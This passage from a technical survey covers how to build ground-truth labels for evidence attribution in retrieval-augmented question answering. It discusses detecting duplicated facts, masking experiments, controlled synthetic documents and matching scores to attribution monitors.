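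FEVER relies on people to find alternative evidence. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) uses language models instead to build tests of document search. It splits documents into 512-token chunks, and a model breaks each chunk into *atomic facts*, the smallest statements that stand alone. It then selects up to three useful facts per chunk. For each one, a search collects facts from other chunks whose vectors are at least moderately similar (a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more), and a language model judges whether each candidate states the same fact. The gold evidence for a question includes every chunk judged to contain the same fact.

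In company annual reports, 63.2% of selected facts appeared in more than one chunk, compared with 49.7% in patents, 25.1% in the U.S. Code and 1.4% in Wikipedia. The problem would therefore rarely arise in a dataset built on Wikipedia. Tracking the copies cost a modest $97 of the $660 Cho and Lee spent building all 2,418 questions.

The weak point is the judgment of equivalence. Eight researchers checked 480 decisions from other stages, but none from this one. Equivalence is hard to judge in annual reports because a company may use the same sentence every year with a different figure. If the judge accepts last year's sentence, the gold set will include a page with the wrong answer. Comparing facts in pairs also misses evidence that answers the question only when combined, like the two half-year figures for the plant.

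Yuan and colleagues apply the same idea to long PDFs with charts and tables. For each fact unit, the *equivalent evidence set* contains the marked gold regions and every strict copy. They list loose copies and combinations separately, as well as *contextual gold*, marked evidence that states no required fact, such as a table caption. About a third of the MMDocRAG questions had contextual gold.

Grouping the copies of each fact keeps the labels short. Suppose an answer needs two facts, one with three copies and the other with four. Choosing one copy of each gives 3 × 4 = 12 minimal sufficient sets, but the dataset lists only seven items in two groups. Each group is also a minimal breaking set, because removing all the copies of either fact loses the answer. This holds if v is monotone, the model can get each fact from any one copy, and no combination of items gives the answer another way.

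Equivalent sets can change the scores of search tools considerably. Yuan and colleagues took 46 questions whose evidence had a copy on another page and checked the first page each tool returned. For BM25, a standard keyword search, 19.6% of these pages counted as correct against the original gold labels and 43.5% against the equivalent sets. ColQwen2, which searches images of the pages, rose from 43.5% to 56.5%. Across all 208 questions, including those without copies, the gain was only 3 to 5 points.

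These sets are incomplete too. In MMLongBench-Doc, the original annotation included 58% of the pages that two human reviewers both listed as supporting a fact. A dataset should therefore label an item outside every set "no support found" rather than "unused". An equivalent set describes what the documents state, so labeling evidence *use* also requires running the model. The masking experiments showed that some copies are not enough for a particular model.

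### Finding copies automatically

To test fact dependence, an experimenter has to mask every copy, and most datasets don't list them. Yuan and colleagues built a four-step procedure that finds copies without annotation, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the first and third steps:

1. *Extract the fact.* The model sees the region under test, the question and the answer. It writes the fact that the region provides as one sentence and lists the key numbers or phrases exactly as printed.
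2. *Collect candidates.* A search takes pages that contain a key string, plus the ten pages that best match the fact by keyword, and selects blocks of text from them.
3. *Verify.* The model looks at each block and answers yes or no: does this region alone state the same claim, with the same entity and the same values?
4. *Mask.* Gray boxes cover the original region and every block that passed.

This method found 47% of the pages with copies, at a precision of 50%. The target Yuan and colleagues had set in advance was at least 70%, at a precision of at least 50%. A reviewer then examined the 28 pages that seemed to be false alarms and found that ten held real copies the annotation had missed. Counting those, recall was 55% and precision 68%. The candidates covered 77% of the pages with copies, so a more accurate verification step could have reached the recall target.

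The procedure did better at the task it was designed for. The table shows the share of correct answers on inputs containing a copy that stayed correct under each mask. The last two columns show how selective the masks were.

| What the mask covers | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-4B (text) | Added blocks that held a confirmed copy | Control answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold region only | 86.2% | 76.9% | 76.0% | – | – |
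| Gold region and verified copies | 37.9% | 34.6% | 32.0% | 61% | 3.3% |
| Gold region and every block with a key string | 20.7% | 19.2% | 8.0% | 27% | 9.5% |
| Every annotated copy | 24.1% | 23.1% | 20.0% | – | – |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the number of surviving answers fell from 25 of 29 to 11 with the automatic masks, and to 7 with masks that covered every annotated copy. The automatic masks therefore achieved 14/18, or 78%, of the reduction achieved by masking every annotated copy, and the figure was about the same for the other two models. With so few answers, the intervals run from roughly 50% to 100%.

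A detector that misses about half of the copies can do this well because it only has to find the copies in the model's input, not those in the rest of a long document. The detector found a copy for 21 of the 29 answers. Masking an equal area of unrelated text instead changed survival by less than 5 points in either direction, so the loss of context doesn't explain the effect.

Plain string matching, which skips the verification step, lowered survival even further. For the text model, survival fell to 8%, compared with 20% for masking every annotated copy, so the string masks must have removed something besides the known copies. They may have covered copies that the annotators missed, but they also covered three times the area and changed nearly three times as many control answers. String matching is useful for collecting candidates, but it is not the better test, because an answer lost under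 its masks may have depended on something other than the fact.

If the answer in the verified test changes when the detected copies are removed, but not when a random mask covers the same amount of area, that is good evidence that the answer depends on the fact. If the answer stays the same when the copies are removed, the detector may have missed one, so the label should be "unresolved".

The detector can also miss evidence that gives the answer only when combined. In the plant example, neither half-year figure states the total by itself, so both would fail the verification question, but the model could still add them. The detector would also miss a copy that exists only inside a picture, because the candidates are blocks of text.

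### Writing documents with known sources

Dataset builders who write their own documents don't have to search for copies of the evidence. If they also invent the facts, a model is much less likely to answer from memory. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures how models treat sources of different reliability, generates documents about fictional entities, so any specific fact a model repeats must come from the context. Because the test can generate new documents, its builders can replace the facts if published ones end up in training data.

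Knowing the source of a fact is only part of the design. The builder also needs matched inputs that differ in one respect. Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, keeps the question fixed and changes the evidence in four ways:

- *Sufficient:* a passage supports the answer, so the model should answer and cite it.
- *Noisy:* unrelated passages accompany the same support, and the model should still answer and cite it.
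- *Insufficient:* only unrelated passages remain, so the model should decline to answer.
- *Conflicting:* another passage contradicts the support, and the model should report the conflict.

The main score is the share of questions for which a model gets all four versions right. With a plain prompt, this was 50% for Qwen2.5-7B, 37.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 85% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Qwen answered 73.8% of the answerable versions correctly, so the main score reflects errors that accuracy on those versions misses.

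EviScope doesn't vary redundancy, because none of its four conditions adds a second copy of the support. The noisy version adds text but no alternative source. A high score therefore can't show that a monitor handles duplicated facts. EviScope also uses real facts from SQuAD, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, so models may know some of the answers. With the plain prompt, all three models declined all 40 questions whose support was missing. This shows that they followed the instruction to rely on the documents, but they may still have remembered the answers.

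A small change to the design would cover redundancy. The following version is a proposal, not something Deswal tested. Invent a plant, write a chart and a sentence that each state its output, and prepare filler passages of similar length about something else. Then give the model four inputs of two items each:

| Input | Is the chart necessary? | Does the answer depend on the stated fact? | Source of the answer |
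|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and filler | yes | yes | chart |
| Filler and sentence | not present | yes | sentence |
| Chart and sentence | no | yes | undetermined |
| Filler and filler | not present | no correct answer expected | none |

This is the four-cell test, except that it replaces evidence with filler instead of deleting it, to keep the input length constant. The entries are the results the builder should expect, but the builder has to check them on each model, since a model might be unable to read the chart or might guess the figure.

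The first and third rows are the most useful pair to compare because the chart is identical in both but necessary only in the first. A monitor of item necessity should label the chart differently in the two rows, while a monitor of fact dependence should label the fact the same way in both. A monitor that has only learned to give repeated facts lower scores would fail the fact-dependence test.

The builder can add the model's memory as a further source. *DataDignity* (2026), a paper on tracing answers to training documents, describes models that were trained further on 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles. The builder could run the same four inputs on a model before and after such training. This would show when memory alone could supply the answer, but not whether it did when a document was also present.

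Invented documents allow this control but are less realistic. They are usually shorter and tidier than annual reports, and they repeat evidence only in ways the builder thought of. Constructed cases are best for checking whether a monitor makes the right distinctions, while annotated documents are best for estimating how often it will need to make them.

### A label record for the plant example

These designs can share one format. The record below is also a proposal, and none of these datasets uses it as is. It separates the questions that a single "used" column merges. The example uses the original five-item input, and its entries follow from the values of v(S) assumed at the start.

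| Item | Content | Necessary alone? | Minimal sufficient set that contains it | Source attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chart) | states the total | no | {A} | undetermined |
| B (sentence) | states the total | no | {B} | undetermined |
| C (first half-year) | part of the total | no | {C, D} | undetermined |
| D (second half-year) | part of the total | no | {C, D} | undetermined |
| N (canteen) | no relevant fact | no | none | no support found |

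The rest of the record applies to the answer as a whole:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt and rule for "same answer" | name and version; exact prompt; "48,000 tonnes" in any format |
| Strict copies | A, B |
| Combinations | C with D |
| Minimal breaking sets | {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} |
| Result with strict copies removed | answer unchanged |
| Result with a breaking set removed | answer lost |
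| Result with no documents | no correct answer |
| Result with a random mask of equal area | answer unchanged |
| Fact dependence | yes |
| Source attribution | undetermined; no separate test |

If v is monotone, filling in the sets takes only five runs, which determine all 32 values. The model has to succeed with only A, with only B, and with only C and D, and it has to fail with only C and N and with only D and N. Every other subset either contains a successful set or fits inside a failed one. The runs with one item removed then partly serve to check whether v is monotone. If removing an item changes the answer when these values imply that it should not, some of the evidence is interfering with the rest.

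The entry "undetermined" needs defending because a column with a definite label in every row is more convenient for training. One of the tools Trinh and colleagues adapted shows what can happen without that entry. It starts from leave-one-out scores, sets negative scores to zero, and divides each score by the total. With k items, it attributes an item to the context if its share is at least 1/k and to memory otherwise. If no score is positive, it attributes everything to memory.

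In the plant example all five scores are 0, so this rule would attribute every item to memory, even though the model has no memory of this plant. With a graded score, if deleting the canteen paragraph lowered the log-probability by 0.001 and no other deletion lowered it, that paragraph would receive the entire share and become the only item attributed to the context.

A separate test can justify replacing "undetermined" with a narrower label. If value substitution shows that the model follows the documents over its memory, the dataset should record that result and the size of the edit. If the two copies are given different values and the model follows the chart, the label should be "follows the chart when the copies conflict". This result does not establish that the model reads the chart when the copies agree.

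### Matching scores and controls to monitors

Which part of the record counts as ground truth depends on what the monitor claims to detect. The matches below are again a suggestion.

| The monitor's claim | Labels to use | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| This item is necessary | single-item removal | precision and recall over items |
| These items are enough | minimal sufficient sets | share of answers with one complete set flagged, and precision over all items in any set |
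| The answer depends on this fact | removal of a breaking set | precision and recall over facts, with unresolved cases left out |
| The answer came from documents or memory | value substitution | AUROC, reported separately for facts the model can recall without documents |
| The model used this copy | inputs with a single source | accuracy on those inputs, and the rate of definite verdicts on inputs with two copies |

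The second row needs both scores. In the plant example, a monitor that flags only the chart has flagged a complete set with perfect precision. One that flags only the first half-year figure also has perfect precision, but it hasn't flagged a complete set. One that flags all five items has flagged a complete set, but its precision is 4/5. All three would have a precision of 0 against the single-removal labels, because no single item is necessary.

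In the last row, a definite verdict on an input with two copies may be correct, but it can't be confirmed from the dataset. Reporting how often a monitor gives such verdicts keeps the monitor from looking accurate only because the builder discarded those inputs.

Every row based on removal needs a run with no documents, since a model may answer from memory whatever is masked. In the masking experiment by Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 0.6% of the questions right without a document, but GPT-6.1 Sol got 8.9%. The random mask should match the evidence mask in area and leave every known copy visible. With a graded score, the builder should compare the score drops from the two masks rather than use a fixed threshold, given how much a random mask lowered the scores in DocAttriBench.

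Value substitution needs different checks. The original value must not remain in the question, a title or a figure from which the model could calculate it, and the edit should be small enough to be plausible.

Ablation tests also need a repeat run with nothing removed if the model's answers vary on the same input. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol identical inputs, its answers changed between right and wrong on 3% of the control questions. Without the repeat run as a baseline, an ablation label would count some of this variation as evidence use.
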